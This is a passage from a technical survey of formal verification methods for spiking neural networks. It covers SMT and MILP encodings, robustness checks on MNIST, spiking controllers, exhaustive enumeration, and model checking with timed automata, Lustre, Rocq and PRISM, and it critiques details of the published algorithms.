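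The reset adds a dependence on the past. If I = 0.9, the LIF neuron above is silent at step 1 and spikes at steps 2 and 3. Suppose the solver starts by assuming silence at step 3, which requires

1.575 − 0.5·s(2) − 0.25·s(1) < 1.

This looks possible, because two earlier spikes would lower the potential to 0.825. The solver can reject the assumption only after deriving that the neuron can't spike at step 1. For a single neuron with a known input this takes no time, but in a network the input at step 1 may depend on spikes the solver hasn't decided yet.

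Each conflict the solver records excludes only the combinations that match every spike value in that conflict. A conflict among 3 spikes excludes one combination in 8, while one among 30 excludes about one in a billion. Conflicts tend to involve more spikes as T grows, because a neuron's potential at step 20 can depend on its own 19 earlier spikes and on every spike it has received. A conflict recorded for one step also doesn't automatically apply to other steps, because the formula uses different variables for each step.

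### Results on Iris and MNIST

Seong and colleagues report that Banerjee and colleagues, in their case study on Iris and MNIST, found that robust inputs tend to take longer to check than non-robust ones. Seong and colleagues also ran the encoding on rate-coded networks as a baseline for their own method, which uses spike times as variables. They used a server processor and 1 terabyte of memory. The table shows their results for 14 images per row, with T = 5 and one flipped spike. FMNIST is the dataset of clothing pictures.

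| Data and hidden neurons | Not robust | Proved robust | Timeouts | Mean time when settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 3,657 s |
| MNIST, 20 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 46,000 s |
| FMNIST, 10 | 1 | 0 | 13 | 97,000 s |
| FMNIST, 20 | 1 | 0 | 13 | 73,000 s |

On MNIST, doubling the hidden layer raised the mean time about 13-fold, to nearly 13 hours. This mean excludes the two runs that timed out, each after more than 250,000 seconds. Including them at 250,000 seconds each makes the increase at least 20-fold.

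Adding time steps had an even stronger effect. With 20 hidden neurons, Seong and colleagues settled a total of 14 MNIST queries at T = 5 and T = 6. Twelve of these appear to be the ones in the table, which would leave only two for T = 6. At T = 7 and above, no query finished within about 250,000 seconds.

These times are rough. According to the accompanying text, most MNIST queries with 12 or more hidden neurons failed to finish within 180,000 seconds, which doesn't fit the 12 out of 14 in the table. The results are still clearly poor. All 28 answers were counterexamples, so the re-run did not prove any network robust. With a budget of one flip, an MNIST image with 784 pixels and T = 5 has only 3,921 allowed spike trains, and running such a small network on all of them would take far less than 13 hours.

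Some of the counterexamples may come from tied spike counts, which are likely with ten outputs and only five time steps. If the formula treats a tie as a violation, the unchanged input may already violate the property, so it is worth running the network on that input and checking the property before starting the solver.

### Controllers that send whole numbers

Gupta and colleagues, who include three of the four people who wrote the 2023 paper, report that its encoding did not scale to networks of the size used as spiking controllers. The encoding also addressed classification, whereas a controller outputs a number, such as a force. Pradhan, King and colleagues (2023) had modelled spiking controllers with timed automata, but Gupta and colleagues considered that approach too limited in scale as well. The method of Gupta and colleagues uses MILP and the solver Gurobi, and takes most of its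 constraints from the earlier encoding.

The method starts with an ordinary ReLU controller. The software framework Nengo replaces each ReLU with a spiking rectified linear neuron and keeps the weights and biases. At each step, the neuron adds its weighted input to the potential left from the previous step, sends the whole-number part of the total as a spike of that size, and keeps the fraction. If the total is negative, it sends nothing and keeps the negative amount. The network receives the same input at all T steps, and its output is the average over those steps.

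In the small network with outputs 4, 6, 4, 6, 5 and 5, one hidden neuron receives 4.6 at every step and another receives 0.5. The output neuron adds up what they send.

| Step | First neuron's total | Sends | Second neuron's total | Sends | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 5 | 1.0 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
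| 6 | 4.6 | 4 | 1.0 | 1 | 5 |

The original ReLU network would output 5.1, and the spiking network's average would be exactly 5.1 after ten steps.

This convergence follows from the reset. Without leak, everything a neuron receives is either sent or still stored. If the input is a constant c ≥ 0, then after T steps

total sent = c·T − remaining potential,

and the remaining potential is at least 0 and below 1. The average sent is therefore at most c and above c − 1/T. In a network with one hidden layer, the difference from the ReLU output shrinks in proportion to 1/T, and the squared error in proportion to 1/T². The measured errors of the inverted-pendulum controller, which has one hidden layer, follow this closely. Its mean squared error was 13.03 at T = 1, 0.529 at T = 5 and 0.132 at T = 10, while 13.03/T² gives 0.521 and 0.130. In deeper networks a neuron may send a spike before the negative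 input that would have cancelled it arrives, so this simple bound no longer applies.

### The MILP constraints

For each neuron and time step, let x be the total, or zero if the total is negative. The constraints for x are those of a ReLU, with a 0-or-1 variable for its two cases. The size of the spike is an integer variable A, equal to x rounded down, so A ≤ x < A + 1. The new potential is the total minus A, where the total is its value before the ReLU.

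The solver needs little branching on these variables when a neuron has no leak and receives a constant input c ≥ 0. Even if the solver ignores the requirement that A be a whole number, the equation for the total sent limits the average to between c − 1/T and c. This may be why the inverted-pendulum query took so little time.

Anyone reimplementing the encoding should check several details of the printed version:

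- Gupta and colleagues write the second half of the rounding constraint as A + 1 ≥ x + ε and give ε as −∞. Taken literally, this removes the constraint and lets a neuron send less than it should, which can cause false alarms. A small positive ε would bring back the unsound gap that occurs with p ≤ θ − ε. Setting ε to 0 is safe, although it lets a neuron with a total of exactly 1 send either 0 or 1.
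- The ReLU constraints use a large constant M, which they give as +∞. MILP solvers accept values slightly off 0 or 1, so with M = 1,000,000 an error of 0.00001 loosens a constraint by 10. Computing M for each neuron from bounds on its potential avoids this.
- The printed input sum contains only the weighted spikes. Since the conversion keeps the biases, the sum has to include them at every step.

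### Choosing the time window

Gupta and colleagues call T the temporal window. More steps usually bring the controller closer to the original, but they take more time and energy. They look for the smallest window that is accurate enough and keeps the output in a safe range, which they compute for the original controller with the tool POLAR-Express.

1. Divide the time between two control decisions by the time the network needs for one step. This gives the largest usable window. For the double pendulum, 0.2 seconds divided by an assumed 0.008 gives 25 steps.
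2. Starting with T = 1, compare the two controllers on 5,000 random inputs. If the mean squared error is too high, move on to the next T.
3. Run the spiking controller on 500 random inputs. If an output leaves the safe range, this window has failed and there is no need to call the solver.
4. Otherwise, ask the solver for an input that pushes an output to or past either limit. If no such input exists, return this T.
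5. If the window has failed, find the range that the outputs do stay in, and let the designer decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, try the next T.

In step 5, Gurobi often timed out when asked directly for the largest output. The method therefore raises the upper limit by 0.01, up to five times, until the solver proves it. It then searches between the last failed limit and the proved one until they are within 0.001 of each other. A timeout counts as a failure, so it can only widen the final range. But the printed procedure goes on to the search even if all five attempts fail, which leaves the upper end unproved. A program should check for this and keep raising the limit.

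The table shows the results for the five controllers.

| Controller | Hidden layers | Largest usable T | T accurate enough and checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 10 | 25 | 10 | in range |
| Double pendulum | 25, 25 | 25 | 6 | in range |
| Single pendulum | 25, 25 | 20 | 4 to 20 | out of range at every T |
| Cruise control, small | 20, 20, 20 | 5 | 3 to 5 | out of range at every T |
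| Cruise control, large | five of 20 | 5 | 3 to 5 | out of range at every T |

The search for the double pendulum took 3.7 seconds. For the three controllers that went out of range, random inputs alone revealed the violations, and Gurobi was needed only to compute the actual ranges. Computing the ranges was much slower. It took 68 seconds for the single pendulum at T = 10, 320 at T = 15 and 9,963 at T = 20, and 23,919 seconds for the large cruise controller at T = 4. Each of these figures covers many queries, so they don't measure how long a single proof takes.

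An output can leave the range without making the pendulum fall or the car crash. Staying within the range doesn't guarantee good control either, because the same range applies to every starting state. The inverted pendulum's range, −15.5 to 15.3, allows strong pushes in both directions, so a controller that pushed the wrong way from every state could stay within it. Only the accuracy test on random inputs would reveal the mistake. A stronger property would limit the difference between the two controllers on each input, but the solver would then have to handle both networks in the same formula.

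### What happens if the window changes

The result for one window does not carry over to another, as the double pendulum showed, and the search stops at the first window that succeeds. For that controller, Gupta and colleagues verified T = 4 in a separate example and T = 6 in the main experiment, leaving T = 5 and every window from 7 to 25 unchecked.

Better accuracy doesn't guarantee a better range either. The large cruise controller should stay between −8.820 and −6.850:

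| T | Mean squared error | Range of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00070 | −8.826 to −6.819 |
| 4 | 0.00038 | −8.920 to −6.811 |
| 5 | 0.00024 | −8.901 to −6.787 |

The average error over random inputs fell by about two thirds from T = 3 to T = 5, but the worst inputs could push the output further past both limits.

The window can also change unintentionally. The inverted pendulum's controller has 0.05 seconds per decision and needs ten steps. If each step takes more than 0.005 seconds on the actual hardware, the tenth finishes too late. If the program then uses the average so far, the proof doesn't cover that output. As with any proof for a fixed horizon, the program also has to clear the potentials before each decision.

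A single query can cover several windows. Given the same input and starting state, the first six steps of a 25-step run are the same as a 6-step run. One can therefore encode 25 steps and ask whether the running average leaves the safe range at any step from 6 to 25. An unsat answer proves all 20 windows safe, but the formula is as large as the one for T = 25 and, judging by the single-pendulum times, can be slow to solve.

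For a controller with one hidden layer and no leak, the 1/T bound covers windows of any length. Let P be the sum of the positive output weights and N the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. If the ReLU controller's output stays between l and u, the spiking controller's output stays between l − P/T and u + N/T. So if the safe range extends below l and above u, every sufficiently long window is safe. The argument fails for neurons with a leak. For example, the LIF neuron that never spikes at a constant input of 0.5 has an average output of 0, however long the window.

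## Using spike times as variables, and comparing with plain enumeration

Under latency coding, the first output neuron to fire gives the label, so verification only requires the time when each neuron first fires. Seong and colleagues therefore built an SMT encoding with one integer firing time per neuron instead of a spike variable for each of the T time steps. They also tried running the network on every allowed input, which was thousands of times faster than using the solver.

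### The constraints

The networks consist of integrate-and-fire neurons without leak. Steps run from 0 to T − 1, and a spike takes one step to affect the next layer. Seong and colleagues number their constraints ξ1 to ξ8. Let s be the firing time of a neuron in layer l, and let s(i) and w(i) be the firing time and weight of its i-th input. In simplified notation, a query then contains these conditions:

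- range (ξ1): l ≤ s ≤ T − 1, since a spike needs one step to cross each layer;
- potential: p(t) is the sum of w(i) over all inputs with s(i) ≤ t;
- firing: s = t + 1 for the first step t at which p(t) ≥ θ, with a true-or-false flag at each step to mark whether the neuron has already reached θ;
- last step: s = T − 1 if the potential doesn't reach θ in time;
- allowed inputs: every changed input time s′(i) lies between 0 and T − 1, and the sum of |s′(i) − s(i)| is at most Δ;
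- violation: some other output neuron fires no later than the one for the original label.

For example, a first-layer neuron with θ = 1 and T = 5 has three inputs with weights 0.6, 0.5 and −0.4. The first input fires at step 0 and the third at step 3. The table shows what happens as the second input's spike time changes.

| Second input fires at | p(0) | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | Neuron's firing time |
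|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 4, by the last-step rule |

The formula needs no reset because a reset happens after a spike and can't change when the first one occurs. The potential in the first row therefore stays at 1.1 after the neuron fires. A leak, however, can delay or prevent the first spike. With γ = 0.5, the potential in the first row would be only 0.8 at step 1, and the neuron would never reach θ. Seong and colleagues left out the leak because networks without it are easier to train. Adding a leak would only change the potential constraint to p(t) = γ p(t−1) plus the weights that arrive at step t, which remains linear.

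Ignoring later spikes is always safe in the output layer, but in a hidden layer it is safe only if each neuron fires at most once. Suppose a hidden neuron connects with weight 0.6 to an output neuron whose threshold is 1. The output neuron stays silent after one spike but fires after two. Seong and colleagues remark that hidden neurons can spike several times, yet their formula gives each one a single firing time. The training method they used, which comes from *S4NN* (Kheradpisheh and Masquelier, 2019), does limit every neuron to one spike. Anyone applying the encoding to another network should check that the network's program has the same limit.

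The last-step rule also comes from this training method, which needs a firing time for every neuron to compute the error. Kheradpisheh and Masquelier therefore give silent neurons a fake spike at the last step during training, but let them stay silent in testing. In the solver's formula, the fake spike is harmless in a hidden layer because it would reach the next layer only after the horizon. In the output layer, it produces the false ties described earlier. Giving silent neurons the value T instead would remove these ties.

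### How many inputs each budget allows

For an MNIST image with 784 pixels and five time steps, a budget of one flip allows 784 × 5 = 3,920 changed inputs. A latency-coded spike can move one step earlier or later, which gives at most 2 × 784 = 1,568. The true number is closer to 784, because a spike at the first or last step can only move one way, and most pixels in an MNIST image are black and fire at the last step.

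For a budget of 2, the allowed inputs also include the original and all changes of size 1:

- flips: 1 + 3,920 + (3,920 × 3,919)/2 = 7,685,161;
- shifts: 1 + 1,568 + 1,568 + 4 × (784 × 783)/2 = 1,230,881 at most.

In the second line, one 1,568 is the number of ways to move a single spike by one step, and the other is the number of ways to move a single spike by two. The last term is the number of ways to move two spikes by one step each. For N inputs the total is 2N² + 2N + 1, which is almost 19 million for a colour image with 3,072 values.

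Seong and colleagues prove that latency coding has an exponential advantage in the number of perturbed inputs when T is at least 8. When the budget Δ is small compared with the number of pixels, the ratio of the two counts is roughly (T/2)^Δ. For Δ = 1 and Δ = 2, this gives 2.5 and 6.25 at T = 5, close to the exact ratios above, and 4 and 16 at T = 8. The advantage grows exponentially with Δ, but only as a power of T. It also comes partly from verifying a weaker property, since a shift budget excludes missing and extra spikes.

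### Why the solver still slows down with more steps

In tests with 20 hidden neurons and T from 5 to 8, the solving time grew exponentially with T. Seong and colleagues had expected it to depend little on T, because the largest possible number of single shifts is 1,568 for any T. On FMNIST, two queries with only six steps timed out after more than 80,000 seconds. But latency-coded queries finished at T = 7 and 8, where no rate-coded query had.

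Seong and colleagues blame how the solver handles the many terms that describe individual time steps. The firing times replace the spike variables, but each neuron still has a potential and a flag at every step. To compute the potentials, the solver must also decide whether s(i) ≤ t for every input and every step. With 784 inputs and five steps, this brings back 3,920 true-or-false choices. These choices are closely linked, since an input that has fired by step 2 has also fired by step 3, but the solver has to work through the links during its search.

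Doubling the hidden layer from 10 to 20 neurons also slowed the queries, raising the mean time for robust MNIST images from 2,660 to about 17,000 seconds. Seong and colleagues see no exponential growth, although a range of 10 to 20 neurons is too narrow to tell.

### Running the network on every allowed input

Seong and colleagues call their alternative direct counterexample search. For each pixel in order, the search chooses a shift, from the largest allowed backward to the largest allowed forward, including zero, and subtracts its size from the remaining budget. It runs the network on each resulting input and returns sat as soon as the label changes, or unsat if it never does. The set of inputs is finite, so the search is sound and complete if it covers them all.

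The table compares mean times for T = 5 and a total shift of 1. Both methods checked the same 14 images per network and found the same numbers of robust and non-robust ones.

| Data and hidden neurons | Result | Images | Z3 | Direct search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 | robust | 11 | 2,660 s | 0.161 s |
| MNIST, 10 | not robust | 3 | 1,616 s | 0.089 s |
| MNIST, 20 | robust | 12 | 17,000 s | 0.168 s |
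| MNIST, 20 | not robust | 2 | 10,000 s | 0.001 s |
| FMNIST, 10 | robust | 3 | 3,074 s | 0.184 s |
| FMNIST, 10 | not robust | 11 | 1,716 s | 0.004 s |
| FMNIST, 20 | robust | 5 | 14,000 s | 0.172 s |
| FMNIST, 20 | not robust | 9 | 10,000 s | 0.009 s |

For robust images, where neither method can stop early, direct search was about 16,000 to 100,000 times as fast. The comparison is fair because both methods used the same networks, images, budget and decision rule. Their results also matched, which makes a mistake in either program less likely.

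Direct search made much larger networks feasible too. With 512 hidden neurons, the mean times for robust MNIST images were:

| Time steps | Total shift of 1 | Total shift of up to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.97 s | 635 s |
| 128 | 3.15 s | 891 s |
| 192 | 4.00 s | 1,138 s |
| 256 | 5.15 s | 1,752 s |

Using four times as many steps took less than three times as long, because each run only has to simulate more steps. Raising the budget from 1 to 2 made it take several hundred times as long. A network of this size can also be accurate. Kheradpisheh and Masquelier reached 97.4% accuracy on MNIST with 400 hidden neurons and 256 steps.

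However, the same budget allows a smaller change to the image when T is larger. The S4NN conversion turns brightness I, from 0 to 255, into the firing time ⌊(255 − I)/255 × t_max⌋, where t_max is the last step. One step spans about 64 brightness levels when there are five steps, but only one level when there are 256. All 14 images were robust at T = 256, but this only shows that the label stays the same when one pixel changes by two levels or two pixels change by one level each, which a person would not notice.

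### The gap in the printed search

The printed pseudocode adds an input to its list only when the remaining budget is exactly zero. For a budget of 1, this leaves out just the original input, whose label is already known. For a budget of 2, it also leaves out every input in which a single spike moves by one step. Up to 1,568 inputs would then go unchecked, and any of them could be the only counterexample.

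The actual program may not have this gap. The pseudocode builds the complete list before it runs the network, but one search with a budget of 2 found a counterexample in 0.002 seconds, far too fast to have built a list of about a million inputs, so the program evidently differs from the pseudocode. As of January 2026, Seong and colleagues had posted only the original August 2024 version of the paper, which doesn't link to the search code, so there was no way to check whether the program has the gap.

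The gap doesn't affect the result for 512 neurons and 256 steps, because all 14 images passed the search with a budget of 1 as well, and the two searches together cover all the inputs. A reimplementation can fix the gap by adding an input when the budget reaches zero or no pixels are left, whichever comes first. Running the network on each input as soon as it is generated also saves memory, since 1.2 million images of 784 bytes each take up almost a gigabyte.

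### What the speed-up says about latency coding

The comparison between rate and latency coding is much weaker than that between Z3 and direct search, because the budgets, decision rules and accuracies all differed. The accuracy gap was 7 percentage points with 10 hidden neurons and 18 with 20 (61% against 79%). The paper's text gives 70% to 80% for latency-coded networks, which doesn't match the 59% for the smaller one. Seong and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy can affect the mean time by changing the share of robust images, but consider this unimportant because the rate-coded queries were slow even when the answer was sat.

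They also did not try direct search on the rate-coded networks. Judging by the 0.161 seconds for at most 1,569 latency-coded inputs, one run of the smallest network takes about 0.1 to 0.2 milliseconds. If a rate-coded run takes about as long, checking all 3,921 inputs within one flip would take less than a second, compared with about an hour for the solver. Most of the speed-up therefore comes from replacing the solver rather than from the coding. Latency coding also helps a verifier because an image always produces the same spikes, so one proof per image is enough.

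Fourteen images are also too few to estimate how robust a network is. Even if the 14 were a random sample and all passed, up to about 19% of all images could still be non-robust at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Count first, then choose the method

Before writing any constraints, one should estimate how long enumeration would take by multiplying the number of allowed inputs by the time for one run. In the search with a budget of 2, the network with 512 hidden neurons and 256 steps took about 1.4 milliseconds per input. The table uses this figure to estimate the times that Seong and colleagues did not measure.

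| Allowed change to a 784-pixel image | Inputs, at most | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Total shift of 1 | 1,569 | 5 seconds (measured) |
| One pixel, by any amount | 199,921 | about 5 minutes |
| Total shift of 2 | 1,230,881 | 29 minutes (measured) |
| Total shift of 3 | 643,751,809 | about 11 days |
| Every pixel, by up to one step | 3^784, or about 10^374 | impossible |

The property in the second row is probably the most useful. It covers every possible value of any single pixel, and checking it takes less time than checking a total shift of 2. The runs are independent, so several processors can share the work, and a budget of 3 is feasible for a few important images. Enumeration quickly becomes infeasible at larger budgets. For event-camera recordings, it is infeasible even at the smallest budget Yu and colleagues used on NMNIST, which was 200 moved spikes out of roughly 2,800 per recording.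 There are more than 10^300 ways to choose which 200 to move.

If the count is small, enumeration has another advantage over a solver because it tests the program itself, including its rounding. The result then applies to that program on that hardware. On a graphics processor, 25,820 inputs changed the speech classifier's label. Dikmen reran them on an ordinary processor, and 26 gave a different label this time. All 13 vulnerable recordings remained vulnerable. Running inputs in batches to save time can cause larger errors. For the same classifier, running unaltered recordings in batches of 256 instead of one at a time changed 619 of 9,981 labels (6.2%). Anyone searching in batches should therefore first confirm that single runs give the same labels.

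Testing the most suspicious inputs first can find a counterexample sooner, but it rarely replaces the full search. Dikmen used the network's gradient to estimate how harmful each move would be, and ranked the moves for each recording accordingly. With the same cut-off for every recording, the search had to try 73% of the moves to find all 13 vulnerable recordings.

For larger budgets, a simple bound may show that the label can't change, without using a solver. In a network without leak, moving an input spike by one step changes each first-layer potential at only one step, by the weight of that input. A total shift of Δ can therefore change a potential at any step by at most the sum of the neuron's Δ largest absolute weights. If a neuron's potential stays further than this below θ before it fires, and exceeds θ by at least this much when it fires, its firing time can't change. If every first-layer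 neuron that fires meets this condition, and the silent ones stay further than their own bounds below θ throughout, the label can't change either. Otherwise, a solver can treat the firing times of the neurons that pass as fixed and search only over the rest. The check takes about the same time for any budget, though fewer neurons will pass as Δ grows.

There is no evidence yet that Z3 can handle the budgets for which enumeration fails. Seong and colleagues used it only for a total shift of 1, where enumeration was far better. The case for a solver is clearer when the inputs are real numbers, because there are infinitely many of them. Gupta and colleagues verified a pendulum controller with such inputs in 0.07 seconds.

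Firing times can also be real numbers, as in event-driven hardware without a clock. Singh, Montúfar and Kutyniok (2026), in *Polyhedral Geometry of Time-to-First-Spike Neural Networks*, study neurons in which each incoming spike makes the potential rise at a constant rate, given by its weight. If C is the set of inputs that arrive before the neuron fires, and there are no delays, its firing time is

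s = (θ + the sum of w(i)·s(i) over C) / (the sum of w(i) over C).

With two inputs of weight 1 at times 0 and 0.4, and θ = 1, the neuron fires at 0.7. If the second input arrives after time 1, the neuron has already fired at time 1. The formula is linear for each set C, so a solver can treat the sets as cases, much as it does the two linear pieces of a ReLU. A neuron with n inputs can have up to 2^n − 1 of these cases, although many may be impossible for a given range of input times.

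Singh and colleagues show that the firing time changes continuously with the input times when all weights are positive. Negative weights can make it jump. Suppose one input of weight 1 arrives at time 0 and another of weight −1 arrives at time 1 or later. The potential reaches the threshold θ = 1 at time 1 and the neuron fires. If the second input arrives at 0.99 instead, the potential stops rising at 0.99 and the neuron never fires. A solver can handle this if the formula includes a separate case for a neuron that never fires, but testing a grid of input times could miss the change.

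## Model checking spiking networks with clocks and probabilities

The SMT and MILP encodings cover a fixed number of time steps. Model checking instead treats the network as a machine that moves between states, where a state records every neuron's potential and anything else that affects what happens next. The simplest kind of model checker collects every state the network can reach, so its answer covers runs of any length. Hosseini and colleagues' upward search for recurrent networks does the same but may never finish. For these spiking networks the search always ends, because the models store potentials as whole numbers within fixed limits. The difficulty is that n neurons, each with k potential levels, can have up to k^n joint states.

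### A neuron as a timed automaton

A timed automaton has a finite set of locations, transitions between them, and clocks that all run at the same speed. A location can limit how long the automaton stays there. The literature calls this limit an invariant, but it is unrelated to inductive invariants. A transition can have a condition, reset a clock to zero, and send or receive a signal. When one automaton broadcasts a signal, every automaton that is ready to receive it takes a transition at the same instant.

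De Maria, Di Giusto and Laversa (2018), in *Spiking Neural Networks modelled as Timed Automata with parameter learning*, build each LIF neuron from three locations, a clock t, and two whole numbers, the current input a and the potential p:

1. Accumulate: for L time units, add the weight of each incoming spike to a.
2. Decide: when t reaches L, set p to a + ⌊γp⌋ and t to zero. If p < θ, set a to zero and accumulate again. If p ≥ θ, broadcast a spike. No time passes in this location.
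3. Wait: after a spike, ignore all input for R time units (the refractory period), then set a, p and t to zero and accumulate again.

For example, let γ = 0.5 and θ = 100, and let the input add 60 in every period. The potential reaches 60, 90 and then 105, so the neuron fires at the end of the third period. With L = 2 and R = 3, the first spike comes at time 6 and later spikes follow every 9 time units.

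The printed list of transitions leaves out the clock reset in step 2, although the accompanying text includes it. Without the reset, the clock would stay at L after a silent period and time could not advance.

Rounding down can also stop a neuron from ever firing. Suppose γ = 0.9, θ = 12 and the input adds 2 per period. In exact arithmetic the potential passes 12 in the ninth period. With rounding it climbs to 11 and stays there, because 2 + ⌊9.9⌋ = 11. A model checker would therefore prove that the neuron never fires, which is false without rounding. De Maria and colleagues prove that a neuron can't fire if θ is at least a_max/(1 − γ), where a_max is the largest input per period, and then consider only neurons with a lower threshold. Here that bound is 20, so the neuron meets their condition but still never fires with rounding. Multiplying the weights and the threshold by 100 fixes this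 example, but gives the potential about 100 times as many levels.

### Checking a property over all runs

Temporal logic describes what happens along the runs of a system. In CTL, the version used here, A means "on every run" and E means "on some run", while G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment". AF(spike) therefore means that the neuron eventually fires on every run.

To check a single neuron, De Maria and colleagues connect it to two further automata. One generates input spikes at arbitrary times, subject only to a minimum gap. The other receives the output and uses a clock s to measure the time since the last spike. They then check

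AG(spike → s ≥ L + R).

With L = 2 and R = 3, this means that two output spikes are always at least 5 time units apart. The model checker Uppaal checks all possible input timings, including non-integer ones. There are infinitely many, so Uppaal groups clock values that allow the same transitions and checks them together.

The neuron resets all its variables after each spike, so it responds to the same input in the same way every time. This rules out several behaviours of biological neurons, such as firing only once at the start of a steady input. De Maria and colleagues give a modified automaton for each of the missing behaviours they discuss. To make the neuron fire only once, they add a location in which it ignores positive input until the input stops.

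Eugene Izhikevich's neuron model avoids such additions by keeping a second variable, u, that past spikes affect. Between spikes, the potential v and u change at the rates

v′ = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I and u′ = a(bv − u),

where I is the input. At each spike, v drops to c and u rises by d. The constants a, b, c and d determine how the neuron fires. Pradhan, King and colleagues (2023), in *Model based verification of spiking neural networks in cyber physical systems*, translated these neurons into networks of timed automata and verified all 20 firing behaviours that Izhikevich had listed. They credit the LIF neuron with only three. A solver for linear constraints can't express the square of v exactly, so the SMT and MILP encodings don't extend directly to this model.

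Pradhan and colleagues also modelled two controllers as spiking networks. One is a PID controller, which corrects an error using its current size, running total and rate of change. The other makes a car follow the vehicle ahead. They applied exhaustive and statistical model checking to these controllers. Statistical model checking simulates many random runs, so it gives a level of confidence instead of a proof.

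### Learning weights from counterexamples

When a property fails, Uppaal can return a run that violates it. De Maria and colleagues use these runs to correct the network's weights:

1. Write the required output as a temporal formula and check it. Stop if it holds.
2. If it fails, use the counterexample to determine whether an output neuron should have fired or should have stayed silent.
3. If it should have fired, increase all its input weights, which also weakens the negative ones. If it should have stayed silent, decrease them.
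4. Correct earlier neurons in the same way. If a spike was missing, for example, excitatory neurons that stayed silent should have fired, and inhibitory neurons that fired should have stayed silent.
5. Check the formula again.

In one example, an input drives neuron 1, which drives neurons 2 and 3, and these both drive neuron 4. Neuron 4 has a threshold of 0.55 and a leak factor of 0.5, and it is required to spike every 20 time units. All weights start at 0.1, so neuron 4 receives at most 0.2 per period. This keeps its potential below 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4, which is too low for it to fire. After three rounds every weight is 0.3, and one spike from each of neurons 2 and 3 adds 0.6, enough to make neuron 4 fire.

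A harder example has four neurons that all inhibit one another. The method found weights that make the first neuron win on every run, and the network settles by time 70.

The loop does not always end. For example, no weights can satisfy a formula that requires two spikes less than L + R apart. Formulas for regular firing need another model checker because they fall outside the part of CTL that Uppaal accepts. A second version of the method corrects the weights during simulation. On the four-neuron example with neuron 4 as output, it took two rounds and arrived at slightly different weights. This version doesn't prove the property, because it checks only the simulated runs.

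### Small circuits in a synchronous language

Lustre is a programming language for systems that react to their inputs at every tick of a common clock. De Maria, Muzy and colleagues (2016) used it in *Verification of Temporal Properties of Neuronal Archetypes Modeled as Synchronous Reactive Systems* to model LIF neurons and six small circuits that recur in the nervous system, which they call archetypes. The archetypes include chains, neurons in parallel, and pairs in which one or both neurons inhibit the other.

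Each neuron stores only its most recent inputs, to keep the memory finite. With a leak factor of 0.5, an input loses 99% of its effect within seven steps. The printed program stores five inputs and multiplies them by 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1, which appear to be 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625 rounded up. A steady input of weight 10 can raise the potential to 210 in the program, while the exact value never exceeds 200. At a threshold of 205, the program would fire when the exact neuron would not. The error in the timed automaton goes in the opposite direction.

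The property is written as a second Lustre program, called an observer, which reads the circuit's outputs and returns true as long as the property holds. One observer counts the spikes from two chains of different lengths and checks that the shorter chain has always sent at least as many as the longer one. The model checker tries to prove that the observer returns true at every step, for every input. De Maria and colleagues compared five model checkers on seven properties.

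| Model checker | Method | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|
| Lesar | convex polyhedra | 0 |
| Nbac | convex polyhedra | 3 |
| Luke | k-induction with propositional logic | 6 |
| Rantanplan | k-induction with SMT | 6 |
| Kind 2 | k-induction with SMT, combined with other methods | 7 |

Rantanplan and Kind 2 use SMT-based induction, and their proofs, like the k-induction proofs for recurrent networks, hold for unlimited time. Uppaal does not use SMT-based induction, and neither does PRISM, the model checker for random systems discussed below.

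Kind 2 was also the only tool that could describe an infinite set of weights for which one of two mutually inhibiting neurons wins. Luke and Rantanplan had to check the weights pair by pair.

In *On the Use of Formal Methods to Model and Verify Neuronal Archetypes*, de Maria, Bahrami and colleagues (2020) used Kind 2 to check networks of up to 20 neurons. On a computer with under 4 gigabytes of memory, the checks took at most 0.25 seconds for single circuits and 0.36 seconds for pairs of coupled circuits. Adding a generator of periodic inputs raised the maximum to 54 seconds.

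### Proofs for every parameter value

A Kind 2 proof covers unlimited time, but only for a circuit of fixed size and for given ranges of its parameters. A proof assistant removes these limits. A person writes the proof, and the program checks every step. Bahrami, Zucchini and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling and Verifying Neuronal Archetypes in Rocq*, worked in Coq, since renamed Rocq. They represent the input as a list of any length and prove each property by induction on that list. For a neuron with one input, they prove:

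- if the weight is at least θ, the output repeats the input one step later;
- if the weight is below θ, the neuron never fires at two steps in a row;
- in either case, the neuron never sends more spikes than it has received.

The first result extends to chains of any length. If every weight is at least its neuron's threshold, a chain of n neurons delays its input by n steps.

These theorems apply to neurons that reset to zero, and the second fails for a neuron that subtracts θ instead. With γ = 0.9, θ = 1 and a steady input of 0.9, the potential is 0.9, then 1.71, then 0.9 × 0.71 + 0.9 = 1.539, so the neuron fires at steps 2 and 3.

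The proof about the negative loop gives an exact condition on the weights. In this circuit, neuron 1 excites neuron 2, which inhibits neuron 1. De Maria and colleagues had shown in Lustre that, for several choices of weights and a steady input, neuron 1 alternates between two silent steps and two spikes. Bahrami and colleagues prove this for all weights that meet certain inequalities. Let e be the weight of the external input and h the negative weight from neuron 2. The pattern appears if e ≥ θ, neuron 2 fires whenever neuron 1 has just fired, and

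e + h ≥ 0 and (1 + γ)(e + h) < θ.

The left side of the last inequality is the potential of neuron 1 after two inhibited steps, so the condition keeps the neuron from firing in either step. With θ = 0.6, γ = 0.5 and e = 0.9, setting h = −0.6 gives a potential of 0.45, and the pattern holds. Setting h = −0.4 gives 0.75, and neuron 1 fires one step too early.

### Neurons that fire at random

Biological neurons don't always respond to the same input in the same way. If firing is modeled as random, the network becomes a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability for each move between states. The model checker PRISM computes the probability that a temporal property holds in such a chain.

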